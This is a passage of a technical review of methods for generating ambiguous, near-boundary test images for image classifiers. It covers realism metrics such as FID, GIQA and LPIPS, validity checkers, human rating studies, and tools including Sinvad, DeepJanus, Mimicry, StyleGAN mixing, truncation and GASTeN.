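The most common measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a generated set of images with a real one. It passes every image through a network trained on photographs, usually one called Inception, and reads the values of 2,048 internal features from a late layer. FID then describes each set by its mean features, μ, and by a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set, the formula is

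FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and 5 and 1 in the generated ones, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower scores count as more realistic, and a set with the same means and covariances as the real one scores 0.

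FID combines realism and diversity in one score. A generator that produced the same perfect 8 every time would score badly because its features would not vary. FID also needs a large set of images, so it can't rate a single one. Teixeira and colleagues needed at least 2,048 images, the same as the number of features. They wanted a separate FID for the low-confidence images among 10,000 generated ones, but the original version of the generator produced too few such images for two of their three classifiers.

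### Scores for single images and for pairs

Generated image quality assessment (GIQA) measures quality and diversity separately, whereas FID combines them. It rates the quality of individual images and uses those ratings to give a quality score for a set. The diversity score measures how varied the set is. Higher is better for both scores.

FID and GIQA can give conflicting results for hybrids. In their hubris study, Teixeira and colleagues compared their generator of 8s and 9s before and after they trained it to produce ambiguous digits. FID rose from 3.19 to 17.67, which suggests a clear loss of realism, but GIQA's quality score rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.83, as did its diversity score, from 0.78 to 0.79. AmbiguousMNIST, an older collection of ambiguous digits, had a much worse FID of 74.40 but the same quality score of 0.83.

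Teixeira and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to the extra variability of images near the boundary and conclude that pushing for ambiguity did not reduce image quality. They also acknowledge that these scores don't account for ambiguity, because they don't allow for the possibility that one image has features of several different real ones.

Another measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), estimates how different two images look to people. It passes both images through a trained network, compares their features position by position at several layers, and weights the differences to match human judgments. This works better than comparing pixels. For example, moving a digit slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes how it looks.

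LPIPS can measure how much a hybrid differs from its starting image, or how varied a set of images is. It doesn't measure realism, since a set of varied but meaningless smudges would have a high average LPIPS. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) therefore used LPIPS only to measure diversity and had people judge validity, which is whether an image shows any recognisable class of the task.

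They studied truncation, a common way to make generated images look more typical. If w is the code of an image and w̄ is the average code, truncation replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

A ψ of 1 leaves the code unchanged, and a ψ of 0.5 moves it halfway to the average. Merabishvili and colleagues used truncated codes to search for images that a classifier only just assigns to another class, and collected 25 images for each setting. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits and for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

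| ψ | Digits: valid | Digits: LPIPS | CIFAR-10: valid | CIFAR-10: LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

Strong truncation made more of the images valid but reduced their variety. The pattern is uneven, though, and a single image changes the share judged valid by four percentage points. The LPIPS value for untruncated digits comes from only 11 valid images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, people already judged 92% of the images valid without truncation, so truncation could raise that share only slightly.

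### Automatic validity checkers

Validity is easier to achieve than realism. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of a digitally altered dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), researchers check validity either with automatic measures, such as the similarity between a generated image and its original, or by inspecting the images.

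Human inspection is slow, so Riccio and Tonella tested whether two automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, could replace it. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A VAE trained on the same images as the classifier reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The checkers reject an image as invalid if the reconstruction is too poor.

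SelfOracle and DAIV set the threshold for rejection differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images, and the tester sets the threshold by choosing what share of those images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%. DAIV also needs a set of images that are certainly invalid, and it picks the threshold that best separates them from the training images. For handwritten digits, the invalid images were pictures of clothes.

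The study used five test generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Two of the generators change pixels, two change the codes of a generative model, and one, DeepJanus, changes a digit's outline. For each of the two digit tasks, every generator produced 100 images that a classifier got wrong, all starting from images of 5s. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus produced 20 such images, starting from images of pizzas. DeepJanus was left out because it doesn't work on pictures that complex.

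In total, 220 people judged the images, with two people per image. Each person chose a class or said that the image showed none. Riccio and Tonella left out the images on which the two people disagreed about validity, which were roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images.

On average, the checkers judged 84% of the images valid, and their verdicts matched the human verdicts 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but most of the images were valid, so a checker could agree with people most of the time by accepting every image. The table gives averages across the generators.

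| | Valid according to people | DAIV agreed | SelfOracle agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| House numbers | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The column for people also shows how often a checker that accepted every image would have been right. Its average is about 88%, ten points higher than the real checkers' score. On ImageNet, the real checkers accepted every image.

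People rejected 95 of the images in the published counts. Of these, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. Neither checker rejected any of the 19 invalid handwritten digits. All 29 images that SelfOracle correctly rejected were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, but it also rejected 46 DeepJanus images that people accepted.

According to Riccio and Tonella, the checkers make these errors because they measure how closely an image resembles the training images. Real MNIST digits have a completely black background, so the checkers rejected many readable digits on a slightly grey one. DeepJanus produced house numbers in pure black and white that people could often read but that looked nothing like the colour photographs in the training data. On ImageNet, the checkers accepted incoherent patchworks because every small piece had familiar textures and edges.

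### Human raters and images that change class

Human judgments also cause problems when the images are hybrids. Riccio and Tonella define a valid image as one to which a person can "confidently assign a label". This makes a digit that nobody can confidently call an 8 or a 9 invalid, even though a test of confidence needs such images. Their survey was less strict. Someone unsure whether an image showed a 5 or a 6 had to pick a digit or answer that it wasn't a digit, and the image counted as valid if they picked either number.

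Two raters are enough to catch an image that obviously shows nothing, but they can't show how evenly people are split. If half of all people read a digit as an 8 and half as a 9, two randomly chosen raters will still agree half the time. Telling an even split from a 70–30 split takes dozens of raters per image.

A valid image may also have changed class. On house numbers, people judged 90% of the images from the generator Sinvad valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original 5. One of the others looked like a 1. A classifier that labels it "1" is right, but the test counts this as an error because the expected label is still 5. Across all five generators, an average of only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their original class.

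Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison of newer generators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, testing VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image step by step.

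The search is the same for all three. It starts with the code of an image that the classifier gets right and changes the code at random. It keeps and recombines the versions for which the correct class has the smallest lead over its strongest competitor, and stops as soon as the lead becomes negative. The resulting images have therefore only just crossed the boundary, unless the last change was large.

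A group of 364 people judged the images, again with two people per image. The table shows the share of misclassified images from the search with the larger step size that both people judged valid.

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 74% | 70% | 40% |
| House numbers | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 100% | 84% | 94% |
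| ImageNet pizzas | 80% | 87% | 100% |

Diffusion models did well on colour photographs of objects and poorly on digits. The VAE's figures for teddy bears and pizzas come from only 14 and 25 images, because the classifier recognised few of the possible starting images for the search. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made images less valid. They attribute this partly to a limit that kept the codes within the range seen in training.

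Two raters judged the images because automatic checkers ignore whether an image still shows its original class. With the larger steps, the VAE produced 99 misclassified handwritten digits. Both raters judged 73 of them valid, but only 36 of those still showed the original digit. Counting all 99 as classifier errors would have made the error count almost three times as high.

In *GIFTbench*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues have since packaged the three kinds of generator and the search as a tool with a web interface. They warn users that a misclassified image may be invalid or may have changed class, and that only checked images are reliable evidence about a classifier.

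### Why few real images lie near the boundary

An invented example with a single feature shows why closeness to the boundary conflicts with realism. Suppose 8s and 9s are equally common, and the feature x measures how far the lower loop is closed. For both digits, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −m for 9s and +m for 8s. The larger m is, the easier it is to tell the digits apart.

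The probability that a digit with feature x is an 8 is then

P(8|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mx)).

P(8|x) lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when x is within ln(1.5)/(2m) of 0. For m = 3, this range is −0.068 to +0.068, far out in the tails of both classes. The table shows how an ideal classifier, which always outputs P(8|x), would perform on real digits.

| m | Accuracy | Digits with an output between 0.4 and 0.6 | ACD of the real digits |
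| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.1% | 9.8% | 0.341 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.1% | 0.477 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.499 |

Real images near the boundary are rarer when the task is easier. With m = 3, only about 6 digits in 10,000 fall into the band. If a classifier is overconfident, the band is even narrower. Doubling the 2mx in the formula would halve its width and leave about 3 digits in 10,000. Weiss and colleagues found 18 possibly ambiguous digits in the MNIST test set, which suggests that real data can be similar.

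The last column of the table follows a rule that holds for any two-class task. Confidence is 0.5 plus the confusion distance, so ACD is the mean confidence minus 0.5. If the classifier is well calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the ACD of real images is the accuracy minus 0.5, or 0.49 for a classifier with 99% accuracy. A set of images with an ACD below 0.1 therefore can't be a representative sample of the data on which this classifier is 99% accurate.

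This makes boundary images difficult to generate. A generator that learns to imitate real images will produce few boundary images, and it has few real examples of them to learn from. If training pushes it towards the boundary anyway, the images may come out smudged or distorted. Teixeira and colleagues, whose generator builds on the original GASTeN, report that the GASTeN paper found it difficult to get a low ACD and a low FID at the same time, and concluded that a generator that consistently does both might not always be feasible.

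### How FID penalises genuine ambiguity

However, a higher FID doesn't prove that the images look worse. The case with m = 3 shows this, because a set can consist entirely of genuine digits. The real data as a whole have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + 3² = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16. The table compares four sets with these data, using the formula for a single feature.

| Set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
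| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative sample of real digits | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Only real digits with P(8\|x) between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 9.75 |
| Only real 8s | 3 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Invented digits from one wide normal distribution | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

The ambiguous digits are all real, yet their FID is 9.75. The entire penalty comes from their narrow spread, since FID compares them with a collection made up almost entirely of clear 8s and clear 9s. A set of nothing but real 8s does even worse, so the penalty isn't specific to ambiguity. FID penalises any selection that changes the mix of images. (The values can't be compared with published FID scores, because those depend on the scale of the Inception features.)

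The invented digits, by contrast, have a perfect FID of 0 because their mean and standard deviation match those of the real digits, even though about 25% of them lie within a distance of 1 from the midpoint between the classes, compared with 2.3% of the real digits. An exact match is unlikely with 2,048 features, but the full formula also compares only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between two sets.

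The rise in FID from 3.19 to 17.67 for Teixeira and colleagues' ambiguous 8s and 9s is therefore hard to interpret. Flaws in the images may explain part of it, but FID would have risen somewhat even if the images were flawless. The quality scores stayed steady, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

A practical solution is to compare generators only at a similar ACD, measured with the same classifier. Their sets then contain roughly the same amount of ambiguity, so a difference in FID is more likely to reflect the quality or variety of the images. Comparing ambiguous hybrids only with equally ambiguous real images is less practical. In the example with m = 3, finding 2,048 such real images would take about 3.4 million digits, and MNIST has 70,000.

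## Blending classes inside a generative model

Blending the pixels of two images tends to show two transparent objects on top of each other. To get one object with features of both classes, researchers blend codes inside a generative model instead. This works well for handwritten digits, where one class can change smoothly into another. For photographs of animals, the same methods still find images that a classifier scores about equally for both classes, but people often see only one of the two classes, or neither.

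### Why mixing codes gives a single object

Suppose every picture in a collection is a row of five pixels with one bright dot, and a generative model has learned to turn a code between 1 and 5 into a dot at that position.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture with code 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture with code 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
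| Average of the two pictures | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picture from the average code, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the pixels of two single-dot pictures gives two faint dots, which no picture in the collection has, whereas averaging their codes gives one dot at full brightness, halfway between the original positions. Similarly, if part of a digit's code describes how far the lower loop closes, a code between those of an 8 and a 9 gives one clean stroke with a half-closed loop.

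Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, compare the two kinds of blend on real images. They use a VAE, whose encoder E turns an image into a code and whose decoder D turns a code back into an image. For images a and b and a mixing weight t, the pixel blend is an ordinary overlay, and the code blend is

D((1 − t)E(a) + tE(b)).

In their examples, the pixel blends look unnatural, while the code blends resemble real images all the way from a to b. The way a VAE learns explains much of this. Training adds random noise to each code before decoding it, so nearby codes have to produce nearly the same image. It also penalises codes that lie far from a common centre. The codes of 8s and 9s therefore end up close together, with few gaps between them that training didn't cover.

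The method can still fail, because the midpoint between two codes does not always produce an image that looks halfway between the two end images. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that features absent from both end images can appear in the middle of the path. A code blend can therefore show a third class, just as an overlay can.

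The model may also be too weak to reproduce the images accurately. When Kang and colleagues made the codes very short, their VAEs turned one untidy 7 into a 3, a 9 or a 4. They also tested photographs from ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier was 67.4% accurate on the originals, 59.5% after an advanced VAE had encoded and decoded them, and 32.6% after a simple one had. None of these images were blended, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from the VAEs. A test of confidence on blended images should therefore include unblended images that have passed through the same model.

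Some pairs of classes have no realistic blend. Kang and colleagues left clothes out of their study with human raters because it is hard to think of an image that could plausibly be both a sneaker and a T-shirt.

### Sinvad: searching near one image

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) proposed searching for test images in the latent space of a VAE. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static, and a search that changes pixels directly tends to add noise without changing what the image shows. Searching the latent space mostly produces images that look like the training data.

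Sinvad starts from the code of a real image a. It makes many copies of this code with random noise added, then repeatedly recombines and alters them. It keeps the images x with the lowest score, where the score is

f(x) = ∞ if the classifier gives x and a the same class,

f(x) = |E(x) − E(a)| otherwise.

The best-scoring image is the one whose code is closest to the original's among images with a different predicted class. It usually lies just across the decision boundary, since moving further makes the score worse. The score involves neither a target class nor a second image. If the result is a hybrid, it is because the shortest path out of the original class led through a region that resembles another class.

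Sinvad's images lie close to the boundary. On MNIST, the average gap between the two highest probabilities was 0.06 for Sinvad's images and 0.996 for real test images. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.13 compared with 0.92. The result for the shrunken ImageNet photographs, 0.04 compared with 0.20, is less informative because that classifier had 1,000 classes and its two highest probabilities were often close even on real photographs.

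### How people rated Sinvad's images

Kang and colleagues claim that Sinvad's latent space matches human perception of what makes an image realistic. To test this, they used Sinvad to generate boundary images from 100 MNIST digits and 100 handwritten letters. For comparison, they also changed the pixels of the same starting images with two standard adversarial attacks, FGSM and C&W, until the images reached the same boundaries.

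About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image looked like each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every generated image received about 30 ratings. The researchers then calculated

confusion score = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|.

A clear 7 rated 5 and 1 scores 1, and an image rated 3 and 3 scores 5. Among the four versions of each image, including the original, Sinvad's was the most confusing for 55% of digit images and 58% of letter images, compared with 25% expected by chance. The ratings of Sinvad's images also favoured the original class less.

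The difference was not large. Compared with FGSM, the effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.26 for digits and 0.30 for letters. A value of 0.26 means that, leaving out ties, a Sinvad image scores higher than an FGSM image in 63% of random pairs. FGSM is also easy to beat on this measure, because an adversarial attack aims to change the predicted class without changing what a person sees.

The evidence for realism is weaker, because nobody asked the raters how realistic the images looked. Kang and colleagues recognised that pure noise, with ratings of 1 and 1, would get the highest possible confusion score, so they also added the two ratings and called the sum "acceptability".

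| | Real images | C&W | FGSM | Sinvad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 6.24 | 6.24 | 6.15 | 6.12 |
| Letters | 6.44 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.55 |

Noise would score 2, so Sinvad's images clearly aren't meaningless. But the sum of the two ratings can't show that a hybrid could pass for real handwriting, because a clean 7 rated 5 and 1 scores 6, the same as a smudge rated 3 and 3. The adversarially altered images also scored about as high as the real ones.

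Sinvad has another use, which depends less on realism. Kang and colleagues changed the score so that the search had to reach a particular class, and counted how often it succeeded for each pair of digits. The success rates roughly matched how similar the digits look. They then trained classifiers with some labels deliberately mixed up between digits that are normally easy to tell apart, such as 0 and 1. When at most 10% of the labels were mixed, the search's success rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. Images between two classes can therefore help reveal labelling problems that are harder to detect from test errors.

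### DeepJanus: moving the strokes of a digit

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, alter images without using latent codes. Their tool, DeepJanus, traces a digit as a set of smooth curves, moves the points that control the curves, and turns the result back into pixels, so the altered digit still consists of smooth strokes. The method only works if the image can be described as a drawing, which is easy for a digit but not for a photograph of a dog.

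DeepJanus searches for pairs of very similar digits where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. It also favours pairs that differ from those it has already found, so that the pairs spread along the classifier's decision boundary.

Riccio and Tonella tried this on two classifiers with the same architecture, one with 99.1% accuracy and one with 84.3%. They showed people 90 misclassified digits from each. One person judged each digit, named it, and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

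| | Accurate classifier | Inaccurate classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People recognised the original digit | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Mean confidence when they did | 0.46 | 1.52 |

The images at the accurate classifier's boundary were also harder for people, as one would hope. But people still recognised the original digit in 77% of them, so most look more like classifier errors than even hybrids. With one rater per digit, the study can't show whether a larger group would disagree about any of them.

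### How StyleGAN separates shape from colour

In an ordinary VAE, one change to the code can affect an object's shape, texture and colour together. StyleGAN, the generator that Karras and colleagues designed, allows more control. It first converts a random code z into a second code, w. It then builds the image in layers, from a grid of 4 by 4 values up to full resolution. At each layer, w sets the strength of every feature:

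new value = scale × (value − mean) / standard deviation + shift.

The mean and standard deviation are those of the feature across the whole image, and the scale and shift come from w. Each layer thus removes the overall strength that the previous layer gave a feature before setting a new one, so changing w at one layer mostly affects details of one size.

Karras and colleagues demonstrated style mixing, which uses the code of one image for some of the generator's layers and the code of another for the rest. In their portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the layers up to 8 by 8 pixels carried over pose, face shape and glasses. The layers at 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the remaining layers mainly carried over colours and fine texture.

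Mixing makes the images less realistic, at least as measured by FID. The table shows the scores for faces made from up to four codes by models trained with and without mixed codes.

| Codes per image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mixing in training | 4.42 | 8.22 | 12.88 | 17.41 |
| Mixing in 90% of training images | 4.40 | 5.11 | 6.88 | 9.03 |

Training on mixes removes much of the damage. But these mixes only combined faces with other faces, which belong to the same class. A mix of a car and a truck is probably harder to generate, because a generator that learns from images of one class at a time has few or no real examples between classes.

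### Mimicry: mixing towards the second choice

Mimicry, the tool that Weißl and colleagues built on StyleGAN, mixes two classes on purpose. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities and a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of images.

1. Mimicry generates an image of the starting class from a random code w₀. If the classifier gets the image wrong, it draws another code.
2. It takes the classifier's second most probable class as the target and generates an image of that class, with code w_g.
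3. It mixes the two codes layer by layer: w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g. Each layer has its own weight κ between 0 and 1.
4. It generates the image for w′, runs the classifier on it and scores the output.
5. An evolutionary algorithm keeps and recombines the best sets of weights, and the process repeats from step 3.

If one entry of the code is 2.0 for a car and −1.0 for a truck, a κ of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × (−1.0) = 1.1. Ordinary style mixing would use either 2.0 or −1.0.

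In StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator, the first three layers tend to control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control mostly colour. Giving the car a weight of 0.5 in the first three layers and 1 in all others should therefore produce a shape between a car and a truck, with the car's texture and colour. Giving it a weight of 1 everywhere except the last layers would produce a car in the truck's colours. Both images might be equally hard to classify, but only the first is the kind of hybrid needed for testing confidence.

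Blending toward the classifier's second choice makes the search more efficient. If a classifier gives some probability to 6 for an image of a 5, the boundary with 6 is probably nearby, and mixing in features of a 6 is a sensible way to reach it. The target can change during the search if the boundary with another class turns out to be closer.

### Where Mimicry's score goes wrong

When there is a single target class, the main score in step 4 is

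|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ is the probability of the starting class and p₂ that of the target. Lower is better. Weißl and colleagues intend the score to reward two things: similar probabilities for the two classes, and a large combined share for them. It rewards the second only while the probabilities differ. The table compares it with boundary distance, the Euclidean distance from an even split between the two classes.

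| Output | Mimicry's score | Boundary distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.30, 0.20 and five times 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.25, 0.25 and five times 0.10 | 0 | 0.42 |

The last output gets a perfect score even though half the probability lies on five other classes, and the image may not show any particular pair of classes. It scores higher than the output of 0.55 and 0.45, although that output is a much better result for a two-class hybrid.

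Weißl and colleagues calculated the boundary distance only for the finished images. Mimicry had lower distances than the other tools on every dataset, although the difference from Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. The flaw may therefore matter little in practice, and using the boundary distance as the score during the search would remove it.

A second score rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones. With this score, many weights moved close to 0 or 1, which makes sense because sets of weights differ most when their values are extreme. Without it, the weights on CIFAR-10 were spread more evenly. The extreme weights made the mixes resemble ordinary style mixing, where whole layers are swapped. This isn't ideal for hybrids, because swapping layers is likely to combine the shape of one class with the colours of another rather than produce an intermediate shape.

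### How Mimicry compared with the other tools

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad and DeepJanus on handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes (seven kinds of fish and three birds). DeepJanus ran only on the first three datasets. All the classifiers used the WideResNet architecture. Each tool looked for ten boundary images per class, with up to 15,000 predictions to find each one.

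The table shows the escape ratio, the share of finished images for which the classifier no longer ranked the starting class in its top two. Such an image may lie on a boundary, but not one that involves the starting class.

| | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Clothes | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | – |
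| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | – |

Mimicry did far better on the harder datasets, but the comparison favours it somewhat. Its score includes the probability of the starting class, so an image that loses this class scores badly. Sinvad's score, as Kang and colleagues define it, requires only that the predicted class change. Sinvad also stopped early on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using little of its budget, because it reduces the size of its changes when the search makes no progress. Sinvad is much faster, though. On ImageNet, 15,000 predictions took about 8 seconds with Sinvad and 413 seconds with Mimicry.

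The escape ratio depends only on the classifier's output. The researchers therefore recruited people online to judge what the images showed, and about 20 per dataset gave usable answers. These raters saw ten images from each tool and ticked every class they could recognise, or none. The table gives the average share of raters who ticked the starting class, the target class, or any class.

| | Starting class | Target class | Any class |
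| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| Digits, Sinvad | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| Digits, DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, Sinvad | 26% | 12% | 59% |
| ImageNet, Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | 24% | 6% | 71% |

Averaged over Mimicry's ten digit images, raters chose the two classes almost equally often. This could mean that each image was ambiguous, as a good hybrid should be, or that about half looked clearly like the starting class and the rest clearly like the target. Only the answers for each image would show which is true.

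On CIFAR-10, people saw the starting class in Mimicry's images five times as often as the target class, although the classifier split its confidence almost evenly between the two. For most of these images, a confidence of 0.5 in the starting class is probably too low by human standards.

Both tools do worst on ImageNet. If the 71% of raters who recognised something had each ticked one of the ten classes at random, about 7% of all raters would have ticked the target class. In fact 6% did, so there is no sign that people saw it in the images. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs the original photograph, which leaves the animal recognisable, while Mimicry mixes features into objects that may look unfamiliar.

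These figures also come from only ten images per tool and dataset, so a single image can change a percentage by up to ten points. Sinvad's lead over Mimicry for the starting class on ImageNet, 24% to 19%, is smaller than that. More raters would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of images.

### Truncation and what it improves

Truncation can make the output of such generators more realistic by moving codes toward the average code, away from extreme codes for which the generator has had little training. A smaller ψ moves them closer to the average. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows the usual trade-off between quality and variety, as well as oversaturated images from a generator trained on ordinary, untruncated codes.

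In the study by Merabishvili and colleagues, truncation made more of the images valid but reduced their variety. This result is limited evidence about hybrids. Two annotators saw each image with its starting class and answered whether it was a valid example of that class. The classifier had already assigned every one of these images to a different class, so a valid image is a confirmed error, such as a digit that people accept as a 5 but the classifier labels as something else. An evenly ambiguous digit could easily have been judged invalid. Truncation helped to find errors on recognisable images, but the study doesn't show that it makes ambiguous images more realistic. Truncation also tends to raise the classifier's confidence, which makes it harder to keep images near the boundary.

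Merabishvili and colleagues compared two ways of reaching the boundary. The first is a simplified form of Mimicry. It truncates the starting code, mixes in the code of a rival class, and uses a binary search to find the smallest share of the rival that changes the prediction. If 50% changes it, the search tries 25%, and if that is too little, it tries 37.5%. Ten steps narrow the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. An adaptive variant adjusts the truncation for each image, which lets some starting images pass initial checks they would otherwise fail.

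The second method uses truncation without mixing in another class. It lowers ψ in steps from 1 until the predicted class changes. This may work because the average code covers all classes, so moving towards it also removes some of what is typical of the starting class.

According to the abstract, mixing has a higher fault detection rate than truncation alone and improves diversity and validity. The paper's results only partly support this. The table shows a selection of these results, with LPIPS as the measure of diversity.

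| | Valid images | LPIPS | Starting codes | "Fault rate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 455 | 4.39% |
| Digits, mixing, adaptive | 15 of 25 | 0.252 | 161 | 9.31% |
| Digits, truncation alone | 19 of 25 | 0.156 | 499 | 3.80% |
| Clothes, mixing, adaptive | 22 of 25 | 0.214 | 169 | 13.0% |
| Clothes, truncation alone | 25 of 25 | 0.227 | 93 | 26.8% |
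| CIFAR-10, mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 | 118 | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 | 158 | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, truncation alone | 16 of 25 | 0.386 | 266 | 6.01% |

The "fault rate" doesn't match its definition. Merabishvili and colleagues define it as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong. By that definition it should be 100%, since the search keeps only images whose predicted class has changed. The published values are actually the number of valid images divided by the number of starting codes. For digits with ψ = 0.6, for example, 20 / 455 is 4.4%. The same division reproduces all 24 values in the paper, apart from rounding. The column measures how many usable images the search yields per starting code, not how often the classifier fails.

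By this measure, mixing in its best setting wins on digits and CIFAR-10. On clothes, truncation alone yields twice as much as the best mixing setting and also beats it on validity and diversity. No mixing setting beats truncation alone on all three measures on any of the three datasets. The paper's discussion calls truncation alone the most efficient way to find faults, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

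Mixing still has an advantage for making hybrids because it adds features of a known second class, so a tester can ask people whether they see both. None of these columns measures that advantage. When truncation alone changes the prediction, there is no particular reason to expect a second class in the image.

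## Steering image generation toward low confidence

The search tools in the previous section need only a classifier's output, but they often take thousands of attempts to produce one image. A tester who also has the classifier's weights can calculate its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Several methods use the gradient to steer images toward low confidence. They can produce thousands of borderline images, but pushing images strongly toward the boundary tends to worsen FID, and few researchers have asked outside raters whether the images look real.

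### Growing two classes in one picture

An image can be steered without a generative model by changing its pixels directly. *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* describes a method that does this, starting from random noise and using VGG-F, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. At each step, the method calculates the gradient of the network's raw score for one class, such as tench (a freshwater fish), and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score. After several hundred steps, the picture shows features that the network associates with a tench. The researchers call this picture a class impression, and they need no photographs to make one.

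Without further limits, the picture fills up with copies of the object, because each copy raises the score. An impression of a Madagascar cat, a kind of lemur, showed two animals after 100 steps and four after 500. To get a single animal, the researchers let the picture grow outward from its most active region, inside a circle that widens over 150 steps. They also penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty removes speckle but keeps clear edges. For example, a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8, while a row with 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has a total variation of only 0.6.

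To make a hybrid, the method grows one class around a single pixel for a few steps and then grows a second class from a different region. The researchers describe their fusion of a fish and a hen as natural, but they judged it by eye and didn't ask anyone else what the picture showed. The image is also unrealistic in a stricter sense, however smooth its texture, because no real animal is part fish and part hen.

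They also give no probabilities to support their claim that neither class gets high confidence, and nothing in the procedure guarantees it. If the fish has a raw score of 14 and the hen has 11, softmax makes the fish about 20 times as probable as the hen, which gives the fish a probability of about 95% if no other class scores highly. The two classes are equally probable only if their raw scores are equal, and the method never compares those scores.

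### Adding a classifier to the training of a GAN

Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, made low confidence part of the training objective. GASTeN is a GAN for two-class tasks, and its training has two stages. In the first stage, a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, as in any GAN, and learns to produce ordinary digits. The researchers then bring in the classifier they want to test and continue training the generator with the loss

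L = L_GAN + α · |C(G(z)) − 0.5|.

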